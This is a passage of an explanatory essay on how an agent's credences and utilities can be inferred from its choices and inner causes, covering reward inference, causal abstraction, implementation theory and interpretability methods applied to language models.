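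The hint could change her choice without changing any of her utilities. Suppose the decision process puts eggplant at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It has no information about where Xi'an noodles belong, so it puts them at 5. The hint then reveals that the noodles rank above another dish that could also have been anywhere on the scale. The higher of two such numbers averages about 6.7, so the diner now chooses the noodles.

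For the dispositional model, Aronowitz borrows the philosopher Thomas Icard's 2016 proposal that a credence is a disposition to produce samples. Icard illustrates this with a Galton box, in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs and pile up in roughly the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from the curve, but nothing in the box records the curve. Aronowitz applies this to preferences. The diner's preference is her disposition to produce one ranking or another in given circumstances, and the fixed ordering is just a convenient way to describe it.

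The models predict the same choices from the same information, but they disagree about how the diner is rational:

| | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference is | A hidden ordering | A disposition to produce samples |
| Her preferences obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No |
| Her decision process does as well as it can with the information it has | Yes | No |
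| Her choices always reflect her preferences | No | Yes |

The dispositional diner could do better than she does, because the underlying pattern isn't hidden from her. An ideal observer could work it out and choose as the diner would after unlimited samples.

Aronowitz argues that we can't use the theory of ideal rationality to decide which model is right, because it isn't about inner workings. A Dutch book argument, for example, counts against any process that leads someone to accept a guaranteed loss, however the process works. To choose the model in which the diner is more rational, a theorist would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of rationality. Aronowitz adds that favouring that model would prejudge whether people are rational, which these models are supposed to help us discover.

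She is right about a theory that only matches situations to choices, but Lewis's theory of persons covers more, including what people say. If a diner tastes the eggplant and says she had wanted noodles all along, her remark is some evidence of a hidden preference.

Aronowitz also doubts that brain data would be decisive. An explicit ranking of dishes in the brain would count against the dispositional model, but the structural model doesn't require one. There is also no good test for identifying such a ranking. Finding a stable brain state that caused the samples might not settle the matter either, since the pegs in a Galton box are also a stable cause of where the balls land.

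The remaining criteria, simplicity and explanatory power, favour the structural model if someone's choices are almost always consistent, and the dispositional model if they vary wildly. Aronowitz thinks people fall somewhere in between. But she observes that noise averages out over many samples, whereas some biases remain, which suggests testing whether diners who think for longer settle on the same ranking whatever else is on the menu. If they do, it is natural to say that they are discovering what they prefer. If the decoy still sways them however long they think, a hidden preference that never shows in their choices explains very little. Such results might resolve the case Aronowitz starts from, but they wouldn't refute her, since she accepts that the details can favour one model.

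### Separating wants from mistakes

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they write programs that infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), divide a person into a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner may be irrational. An observer sees only what the two produce together, and many pairs produce the same behaviour. Three of them would make Ana take her umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25:

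| Reward | Planner | Result at a 0.3 chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Her original utilities | Picks the act with the highest expected utility | Carries, because 7.4 is higher than 7.0 |
| The same utilities with a minus sign | Picks the act with the lowest expected utility | Carries, because −7.4 is lower than −7.0 |
| Zero for every outcome | Carries above 0.25, whatever the reward | Carries, because 0.3 is above 0.25 |

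With the reversed reward, Ana wants a soaking more than anything else and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out such pairs by choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The perverse pair differs from the sensible one only by a minus sign and the word "lowest" in place of "highest", so its description is almost as short. A planner that ignores the reward can be just as simple, because it only has to describe the behaviour.

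The correct description of a real person will probably be longer than any of these, because it has to separate her wants from her mistakes. Suppose Ana leaves her umbrella behind when she picks up her work bag. The correct description has to include whether the bag distracts her or she wants a free hand, which a description of only her behaviour can leave out.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a related result about any system with inputs and outputs, including a thermostat. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is always some goal and some set of beliefs for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, one can always attribute to the system the belief that ever doing anything else would make its goal impossible to reach. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would often be useful, but their framework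 has no way to rank it below the others.

They also show that a sensible person's actions can suggest the wrong credence. Someone who only needs to succeed once should act as if her earlier attempts failed, because her next attempt matters only if they did. Suppose Ana posts an important form and thinks it 90 per cent likely to have arrived, but posts a copy anyway. An observer could just as reasonably conclude that she is certain the first one was lost.

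So a researcher can't infer people's rewards without assuming something about how they choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferences far more than differences between the kinds did. In one example, a shortsighted agent on a grid walks to a reward near the bottom because it can't see far enough to notice a better one at the top. A program that assumes the agent sees the whole grid and usually takes the better route will infer that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

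Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour that the assumed model misses can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large, if someone designs the bias to mislead. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked these results with simulated and human data.

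In a common model of choice, the odds that someone picks A over B are *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the difference in utility. If she picks A 60 per cent of the time, the inferred difference is 0.41, and at 61 per cent it is 0.45. At 99.9 per cent it is 6.9, at 99.99 per cent it is 9.2, and it grows without limit as the figure approaches 100. So when people nearly always choose the same option, a tiny mistake about how often they slip and pick the other one can greatly change the inferred utilities.

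Hong and Bhatia's proportional limit is encouraging for researchers whose model of human choice is already nearly right, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a model from behaviour alone, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

### What an approximate fit leaves open

An interpreter who tolerates some wrong predictions can choose from even more interpretations. Suppose that the chance of rain is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the year, that Ana's credence always matches it, and that she always follows the original table. If the interpreter accepts mistakes on up to 5 per cent of mornings, they can suppose that she starts taking the umbrella at any credence between 0.20 and 0.30. With the other utilities unchanged, her utility for a soaking could then be anything from −2 to about 1.3.

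A loose fit between someone's choices and decision theory also rarely shows whether they follow causal or evidential decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the theories on problems designed so that their recommendations differ. One is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who run the same program must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate.

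MacDermott and colleagues remark that people rarely encounter exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of what they will do. Both theories give an act the same score if it provides no evidence about anything except its own effects. Most everyday choices seem to be like this, including Ana's. The theories can also agree in strange problems. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the agent can already see what they contain, so her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

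Suppose Ana decides whether to take an umbrella on 1,000 mornings and also faces one ordinary Newcomb problem, in which she takes only the closed box. If causal and evidential decision theory both predict all her umbrella choices, causal decision theory is right about 99.9 per cent of her choices. An interpreter who accepts a close fit would have no reason to reject it, even though the one choice it gets wrong is the only one that distinguishes the two theories.

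### Choosing the most reasonable interpretation

Lewis's remedy was to limit which beliefs and desires an interpreter may ascribe. He thought that when several interpretations fit a person's choices equally well, the interpreter should prefer attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. Philosophers call this a principle of charity, or of humanity. If a combination of beliefs and desires always has a more reasonable alternative that fits equally well, it is ineligible, so nobody can have it.

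This deals well with some of the odd interpretations. If Ana has just seen a reliable forecast that gives rain a 30 per cent chance, a credence of 0.3 is more reasonable than one of 0.6. It would also be unreasonable to want a soaking above all else and always avoid one. But a gloomy woman might unreasonably ignore the forecast and have a credence of 0.6 in rain, along with the utilities in the rescaled table. She would act just as Ana does, so an interpreter who chose the more reasonable attitudes would be wrong about her. If Lewis's limits exclude her attitudes, no such woman is possible, which is hard to believe. Elliott adds that Lewis said little about what the limits are and gave little argument that they would be enough.

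In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci criticise a principle they call Rationality-Max, which they attribute to Lewis, Robert Williams and Adam Pautz. On this principle, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most rational overall, counting both how well their beliefs fit their evidence and how well their acts fit their beliefs and desires. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that the principle fails whether or not the same evidence can justify different beliefs.

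Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence permits him either to believe that the next one will be green or to remain unsure. A bold Karl believes it and goes looking because he loves green emeralds, while a cautious Karl is unsure and goes looking partly because he also loves blue ones. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that the two could have the same desires and be disposed to act alike in every way. If so, nothing in their evidence or actions would make one bold and the other cautious.

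This is doubtful if both men care only about winning, because two people with the same utilities but different credences should disagree about some bet on the colour. But Buchanan and Dogramaci have a more general argument that allows the desires to differ. They argue that practical rationality requires only that beliefs and desires fit together, so an interpreter can pair either belief with desires that make the same actions rational, as in Ana's two tables.

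Suppose that evidence always justifies exactly one set of beliefs. Under Rationality-Max, the interpreter would ascribe those beliefs to Karl and then choose desires that make everything he does rational. Karl and nearly everyone else would then count as perfectly rational, which is absurd. A defender of the principle could say that some desires are irrational in themselves, such as wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Buchanan and Dogramaci think there are few such desires, if any, but such desires would have to be common to explain how irrational people sometimes are.

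The absurd result depends on letting the interpreter make Karl's desires as detailed as she likes. For example, she could make the Allais choices rational only by treating a missed certain million as a special kind of loss. If she couldn't distinguish outcomes this finely, some of Karl's choices would remain irrational. But that restriction would come from a limit on what people can desire, as Lewis proposed, rather than from maximising rationality. An interpreter could also expect ordinary human mistakes, as Elliott thinks Lewis intended. Karl could then be irrational even if his evidence justified only one set of beliefs.

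Neither change helps when two reasonable interpretations fit equally well. Lewis's answer is that the truth is then indeterminate. This is hard to accept if one interpretation gives Ana a credence of 0.3 in rain and the other gives her 0.6, because there would be no fact about whether she expects rain. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact has to look beyond her choices and her evidence, perhaps to the internal states that cause her choices.

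## Matching the inner causes as well as the choices

Imagine two devices that choose exactly as Ana does. Each receives the chance of rain, as a whole-number percentage, and a question about what to do. The first, the calculator, stores the forecast as a credence in rain. It also stores utilities, works out the expected utility of each act and picks the act with the highest. The second, the lookup table, has a separate entry for every combination of forecast and question, and prints the answer in that entry. Both devices choose to take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 25 per cent, dry the washing indoors if it is above 40 and cancel a picnic if it is above 50.

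Suppose the forecast is 20 per cent, and an engineer changes the calculator's stored credence from 0.2 to 0.6. The calculator now takes the umbrella, dries the washing indoors and cancels the picnic, because all three choices depend on that number. The lookup table has no such number, so if the engineer rewrites its umbrella answer for a 20 per cent forecast, the other two answers stay the same.

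The same difference appears when the engineer changes a utility. If the engineer lowers the calculator's utility for a soaking from 0 to −5, the calculator starts taking the umbrella at 16 per cent instead of 26. The engineer has to rewrite ten entries in the lookup table to get the same result, one for each forecast from 16 to 25 per cent.

On the behavioural reading, the calculator and the lookup table both have a credence of 0.2 in rain. On a stronger standard, an agent instantiates decision theory only if both its choices and their inner causes match the theory. Only the calculator meets this standard. To handle a new decision, such as whether to water the garden, the calculator needs just a few more utilities because it can reuse its credence in rain, whereas the lookup table needs 101 more entries.

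A drawback of the stronger standard is that someone who always chooses sensibly might turn out to have no credences. The standard is also hard to test in people, and even the stimulation experiments on monkeys changed values, not credences. Lewis's definition only partly meets this standard, because he often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state, which could have the right causes and effects without a separate part for each credence.

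### Two routes to the same result

To say exactly what a match requires, we need an implementation function, a rule that assigns to each physical state of a system a state of the theory. Suppose the calculator stores its credence as a voltage, and the implementation function reads 3.0 volts as a credence of 0.3. The calculator then detects dark clouds, which are twice as likely on a wet day as on a dry one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of rain should rise from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, which is a credence of about 0.46. There are two ways to get from the original voltage to the new credence:

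map, then step the theory: 3.0 volts → 0.3 → 0.46

step the system, then map: 3.0 volts → 4.6 volts → 0.46

The system matches the theory if the two routes always give the same result. If *f* is the implementation function and *s* is a physical state, the condition is

*f*(next physical state after *s*) = next state of the theory after *f*(*s*)

If the clouds raised the voltage only to 3.5, the second route would give 0.35 and the condition would fail.

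Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the same idea to interventions. They call the simpler model a causal abstraction of the system if changing the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the model. In their notation,

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the physical system, *H* is the model, *i* is a change to the system, ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the model, and τ translates states of the system into states of the model.

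A variable in the model need not correspond to a single component. Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network and a model of it in which one variable records whether the first two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal. The mapping reads this variable from two units in the network's first hidden layer. One unit holds the larger of *x*₁ − *x*₂ and 0, and the other holds the larger of *x*₂ − *x*₁ and 0. The two units have the same value only if the inputs are equal, and neither unit alone is enough to tell whether they are. A credence could likewise be spread over many brain cells.

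The condition can exclude some interpretations that choices leave open. The rescaled interpretation of Ana raised her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, halved her utilities for rain and multiplied her utilities for dry weather by 1.75. To apply it at other credences, an interpreter multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5. Suppose the calculator holds the score for carrying the umbrella in its own register, and compare two situations:

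| Stored credence and utilities for carrying | Score in the register | Score on the rescaled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, with 6 for rain and 8 for dry | 7.6 | about 8.9 |
| 0.3, with 2 for rain and 10 for dry | 7.6 | 7.6 |

The register holds 7.6 both times, so a rule based only on the register can't assign it 8.9 in one case and 7.6 in the other. The rescaled interpretation therefore fails if the mapping must determine each variable's value from its own part of the device.

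This result depends on including the scores in the theory. If the theory includes only the ranking of acts, as the earlier graph did, the rescaled interpretation passes, because rescaling never changes which act ranks higher. The interpretation on which Ana most wants to get soaked and always picks the worst act passes even with the scores included. The interpreter can flip the sign of every stored utility and score, and read "pick the highest" as "pick the lowest".

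### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that suitable mappings are far too easy to find. He claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

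Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep altering it slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. We can call all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and the rest "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. With more labels, the same rock could go through all the credences Ana has in a week.

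Chalmers answers that the transitions have to be reliable. A rock in state A would have to go to state B however it came to be in A, but a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it to a different state. The mapping must also cover transitions that don't occur, which Putnam's labels don't do, because they cover only what the rock actually did. If the theory implies that Ana would have taken her umbrella after a gloomier forecast, her physical state must be one that would have led her to take it.

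Chalmers then strengthens Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock provides reliable transitions, and the dial provides extra states to represent runs that didn't happen, since each setting can stand for a different starting point. Any object with both parts therefore implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, which responds to what happens around it.

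Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. If an object also records every input it receives, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and a mapping can assign each history the state the automaton would have reached. Any object with such a record and a dial then implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, one machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a record and a dial, the first machine would implement the second. Similarly, two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

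This loophole applies to the lookup table. Suppose the table receives its evidence first and the questions later, so it has to keep a record of the evidence. We could then map every record that supports a credence of 0.3 to that credence, and the credence would always change as Bayes' rule requires.

Chalmers closes most of the loophole by requiring more structure. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, such as a credence, a utility and a ranking. To implement it, a system needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions have to interact correctly in every combination of their states, including combinations that never arise. The lookup table fails this test because it has no separate regions for credence and utilities that an engineer could vary independently.

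A false implementation is still logically possible if every component records the past states of all the others. But with three components, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic system could do this. He still thinks the definition should exclude such systems, but leaves open how.

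In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on a particular run. Chalmers agrees that a trace is easy to match, so they disagree about whether the transitions unused in that run matter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related worry about consciousness in 1989. It seems implausible that blocking an idle connection in someone's brain could change her experience.

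This worry is weaker for credences than for experiences. Ana's credence in rain includes a readiness to take the umbrella, move the washing and cancel the picnic, even if she faces only one of those choices today. If an engineer removed everything that would have made her respond to the other two, we would naturally say that her state of belief had changed.

### Ku's decision algorithm

Chalmers's definition allows one system to implement many automata. June Ku has proposed a way to choose the one that describes an agent's decisions. She wants to specify what people value precisely enough for an artificial intelligence to act on it. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of each brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* states that a brain's decision algorithm is the one that best meets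 these demands:

- An implementation function maps brain states to decision states, and the two routes from a brain state to a decision event always give the same result.
- The algorithm greatly compresses the brain's causal transitions.
- It is probabilistically coherent.
- It is instrumentally rational, both in what it does and in how it decides what to value.
- It explains as much as possible.

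The demands exclude different mistakes. The interpretation with the minus sign passes the first but fails the fourth, because an agent that always picks the worst act isn't instrumentally rational. An algorithm that covers only umbrellas might pass the first four, but it explains too little. The compression demand excludes Putnam's labels for the rock, as long as the length of the implementation function counts too. Otherwise a theorist could make the algorithm very short by moving all the complexity into that function.

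The summary lists these demands without weights, and they conflict when a brain fits decision theory badly. Suppose Ana's work bag is by the door on half of all mornings, and that it pushes her towards leaving the umbrella by 0.5. If her credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bag changes her choice on one morning in 32. Three algorithms are worth considering:

| Algorithm | Do the two routes agree about what she does? | Is it rational? | What does it cover? |
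|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | On 31 mornings out of 32 | Yes | Every morning |
| Maximise expected utility, plus a push from the bag | Always | Not entirely | Every morning |
| Maximise expected utility when the bag is elsewhere | Always | Yes | Half of all mornings |

If the two routes must *always* agree, the first algorithm fails, however rational it is. The choice between the other two then depends on whether rationality matters more than coverage. If a theorist relaxes the first demand instead, she has to decide how many disagreements a gain in rationality is worth. If she valued rationality highly enough, she could choose an algorithm that Ana's brain hardly follows. The second algorithm seems to best deserve to be called an account of Ana's choices, because it includes a mistake she actually makes. But this judgement puts the causal match ahead of rationality, a ranking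 that isn't in the list.

Nobody can yet apply the proposal to a brain. Ku says the only part of her code she knows to be uncomputable is a measure of the shortest possible description, which an approximation could replace. She adds that the rest might still take an absurdly long time to run.

### Biehl and Virgo's consistency test

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a more limited test. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must act without seeing the true state of the world, but it receives signals that depend on that state. Its rewards depend on the state and on its actions, and it tries to maximize its total expected reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

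Their test applies to a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. An interpretation assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. The interpretation is acceptable only if the machine's new state after each input corresponds to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, and each output is the best action given the machine's current probabilities.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its credence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is certain of state 2. Under this interpretation, its next action leaves the world equally likely to be in either state, and the signal it then receives is three times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. By Bayes' rule, its credence in state 1 should now be 0.25, and the number does change to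 0.25. The machine's outputs also match the best solution to this problem, which E. J. Sondik published in 1978.

Biehl and Virgo ask whether a machine's own dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals someone ascribes to it. Those beliefs can be false, since a machine can reason consistently from a very inaccurate model of the weather. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with Dennett's, in which the test is whether ascribing beliefs improves an observer's predictions.

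The test applies to the inside of a machine, but it is less strict than Chalmers's requirements. The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation, so no part of the machine has to store a utility. A lookup table that records all its evidence can therefore pass. Each record corresponds to the right credence, each new piece of evidence leads to the right new record, and the table gives the best action. The rescaled interpretation of Ana's umbrella choice also passes, since under it she still updates by Bayes' rule and picks the same acts.

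However, the test is too strict for people because it requires exact Bayesian updating. Biehl and Virgo leave approximate inference outside its scope. Ana would fail the test if dark clouds should raise her credence to 0.46 and her brain reached 0.45.

### Nine interventions out of ten

An obvious remedy is to allow some mistakes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the theory of causal abstraction to models that only approximate a system. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), this framework also covers probabilistic models, so the simpler model can include uncertainty.

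Researchers who study neural networks often score a mapping by interchange intervention accuracy. To test the calculator this way, a researcher would run it on a morning with a 20 per cent forecast of rain and again on a morning with a 60 per cent forecast. The researcher would then copy the state of the part that supposedly holds the credence from the second run into the first, and leave everything else alone. The theory predicts that the calculator will now take the umbrella. The score is the share of such swaps in which the calculator does what the theory predicts.

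A part with no effect on the decision can still score nine in ten, because many swaps shouldn't change the choice. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a swap should change the umbrella decision only 37.5 per cent of the time, so such a part would score 62.5 per cent. In a dry town where the chance of rain exceeds 25 per cent on one day in twenty, a swap should change the decision only 9.5 per cent of the time, and the same part would score 90.5 per cent. To learn much from the score, a researcher has to include plenty of swaps that should change the choice.

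The pattern of failures matters too. If the one failure in ten occurs at random, Ana may just have a noisy credence. But if all the failures involve near-certain outcomes, as the Allais choices would suggest, her brain combines credences and utilities by a different rule.

### Mappings that make the test too easy

The score also depends on which mappings a researcher may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the mappings, any neural network that performs a task matches any algorithm that performs the same task. They consider swaps that use only states the network can reach from its inputs or from other such swaps. They also assume that:

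- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer of the network;
- every layer can reach a state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The second assumption makes each layer something like Chalmers's record of inputs. Because a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover from that activity any value the algorithm would have computed. For a network that chooses as Ana does, the theorem implies that expected utility theory would fit its internal activity perfectly, and so would any other algorithm that makes the same choices. We would then learn no more from looking inside the network than from watching what it does.

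Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They trained a small network to check whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. Linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the network's activity, worked worse in the last layer than in earlier ones, while flexible non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. With the most flexible mappings, even networks with random connections scored over 80 per cent.

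They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical problem, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear mappings matched the algorithm to models of every size even before training, when the models couldn't do the task, so those mappings didn't reveal how the models solved it.

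Restricting the mappings doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. The researchers tested two algorithms of this kind by matching their steps to groups of neurons. Both matched the network's behavior under every intervention, and together they could be mapped onto it in 159 ways.

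Méloux and colleagues also reversed the order, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they repeated the first method on many small networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one valid mapping. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reliably narrow the candidates to one.

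These results matter less if the surviving interpretations agree about what we want to know. Two algorithms might both include a state that rises with the evidence for rain and affects several choices, and differ only in how they compare the acts. Ana would then have something like a credence on either interpretation. But if one of the surviving interpretations includes no such state, passing the test can't establish that she has one.

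### Which mappings to allow

Chalmers's main restriction is that each variable must have its own physical region. The best argument for it is that without some requirement of independence, a system with many interacting parts would be no harder to implement than an automaton with no parts. But he recognises that this restriction may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times. He suggests that a weaker kind of independence might be enough.

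Chalmers also considers requiring that each transition have a uniform mechanism behind it, or that the states in the mapping be causally relevant to what the system does. A relevance rule would exclude a record that sits in the machine without affecting what it does. But it might also exclude the genuine prime-checking machine, whose calculations never affect its output of zero. He doesn't work out either rule in detail.

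Researchers who study neural networks often allow only linear mappings. In the name task, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas flexible mappings scored well throughout training. This makes the linear scores look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. They also cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Nobody has shown that a brain must encode credences linearly.

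The most promising restriction is that a mapping should work on cases the researcher didn't use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on names absent from the training examples, the mappings failed. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The restriction is justified both because it excludes bad examples and because we ascribe credences partly to predict what people will do in new situations.

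Méloux and colleagues suggest another restriction, that an explanation should account for all of the system's lower-level states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They found that training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. This result supports testing a supposed credence on several decisions.

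In Ana's case, a researcher could find a mapping using only her umbrella decisions, then change the state it identifies as her credence in rain and see what she does about the washing and the picnic. If all her choices change as the theory predicts, the state plays much of the role of a credence. If her umbrella and washing decisions change but her picnic decision doesn't, the researcher has to decide how many kinds of choice a state must guide to count as a credence, because none of these restrictions specifies how many.

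## Credences and utilities in machines

Researchers can test a language model in ways they can't test a person. They can ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier times, read the activity of every unit in its network, and change that activity during a calculation. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text will continue. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to reply as a helpful assistant would.

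Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that dark clouds are gathering and asks whether to hold her party in the garden or a hall. It recommends the hall and suggests bringing an umbrella. We would naturally say that the chatbot thinks rain is likely and wants her to stay dry. Whether that is literally true depends partly on whether having beliefs and desires requires that behavior have the right inner causes.

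### Explaining a chatbot by its beliefs

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism about chatbots by analogy with geology. Tectonic plates exist if the best theory of the geological data includes them. Similarly, if the data of psychology is behaviour, beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Such beliefs would be real, not merely "as if", even if the network had no separate part for each one. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) also applies interpretationism to language models.

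*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. Some pure versions might imply that a thermometer believes it is 20 degrees. Dennett avoids this by ascribing beliefs to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The paper concludes that, on every viable interpretationist theory, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires.

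Ana's chatbot passes Dennett's test more easily than a thermometer, because nobody could predict its advice by working through billions of multiplications. But a rival explanation treats the chatbot as an artefact that writes whatever a helpful assistant would write. An interpretationist can reply that we can only apply this explanation to a new question by working out what a helpful assistant would believe and want. That is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the beliefs belong to the chatbot or to an assistant it portrays.

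### Reading credences from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking inside the system as well. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be cooler or having a credence of 0.6 in rain. One aim is to build a "thought logging" system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. The log for Ana's chatbot might record that its credence in rain rose when she mentioned the clouds.

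Chalmers assesses several existing methods for this purpose, each of which has an obvious limitation as a thought log. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's internal activity. It finds only what someone trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, but a feature for rain need not distinguish expecting rain from hoping for it. Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, but this text may not match the process that produced the answer.

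To decide whether an internal state deserves to be in the log, we need a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* spells out. Here is how they might apply to a state that supposedly holds the chatbot's credence in rain:

| Condition | What it requires | Possible test |
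|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right where we would expect the system to be right | It is higher for descriptions of wet days than of dry ones |
| Coherence | It fits together with the system's other beliefs | The credences in rain and no rain add up to about 1 |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | The method that finds credences about rain also finds credences about trains |
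| Use | It helps to produce what the system does | Raising it makes the chatbot recommend the hall |

The use condition matters most for decision theory. A probe can find information that has no effect on the output, just as a detective can infer the weather from a wet coat that affects no one's decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein don't rely on use alone, and they cite experiments that show the limits of single criteria. A state that only made the chatbot say "hall", for example, would affect its advice without being a belief about rain.

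### Turning forced choices into utilities

Most measurements so far concern utilities. An early paper, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), tested GPT on budget choices about risk, time, other people and food, and used the cost efficiency index and three similar measures to score how consistent its choices were. Later researchers took this as evidence of rational choice in small, restricted tasks, and began asking about a much wider range of outcomes.

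In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The options, labelled A and B, came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

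They then fitted utilities that vary randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the kayak averages 0.8, ten dollars averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 0.8, so the model should pick the kayak about 79 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the recorded choices.

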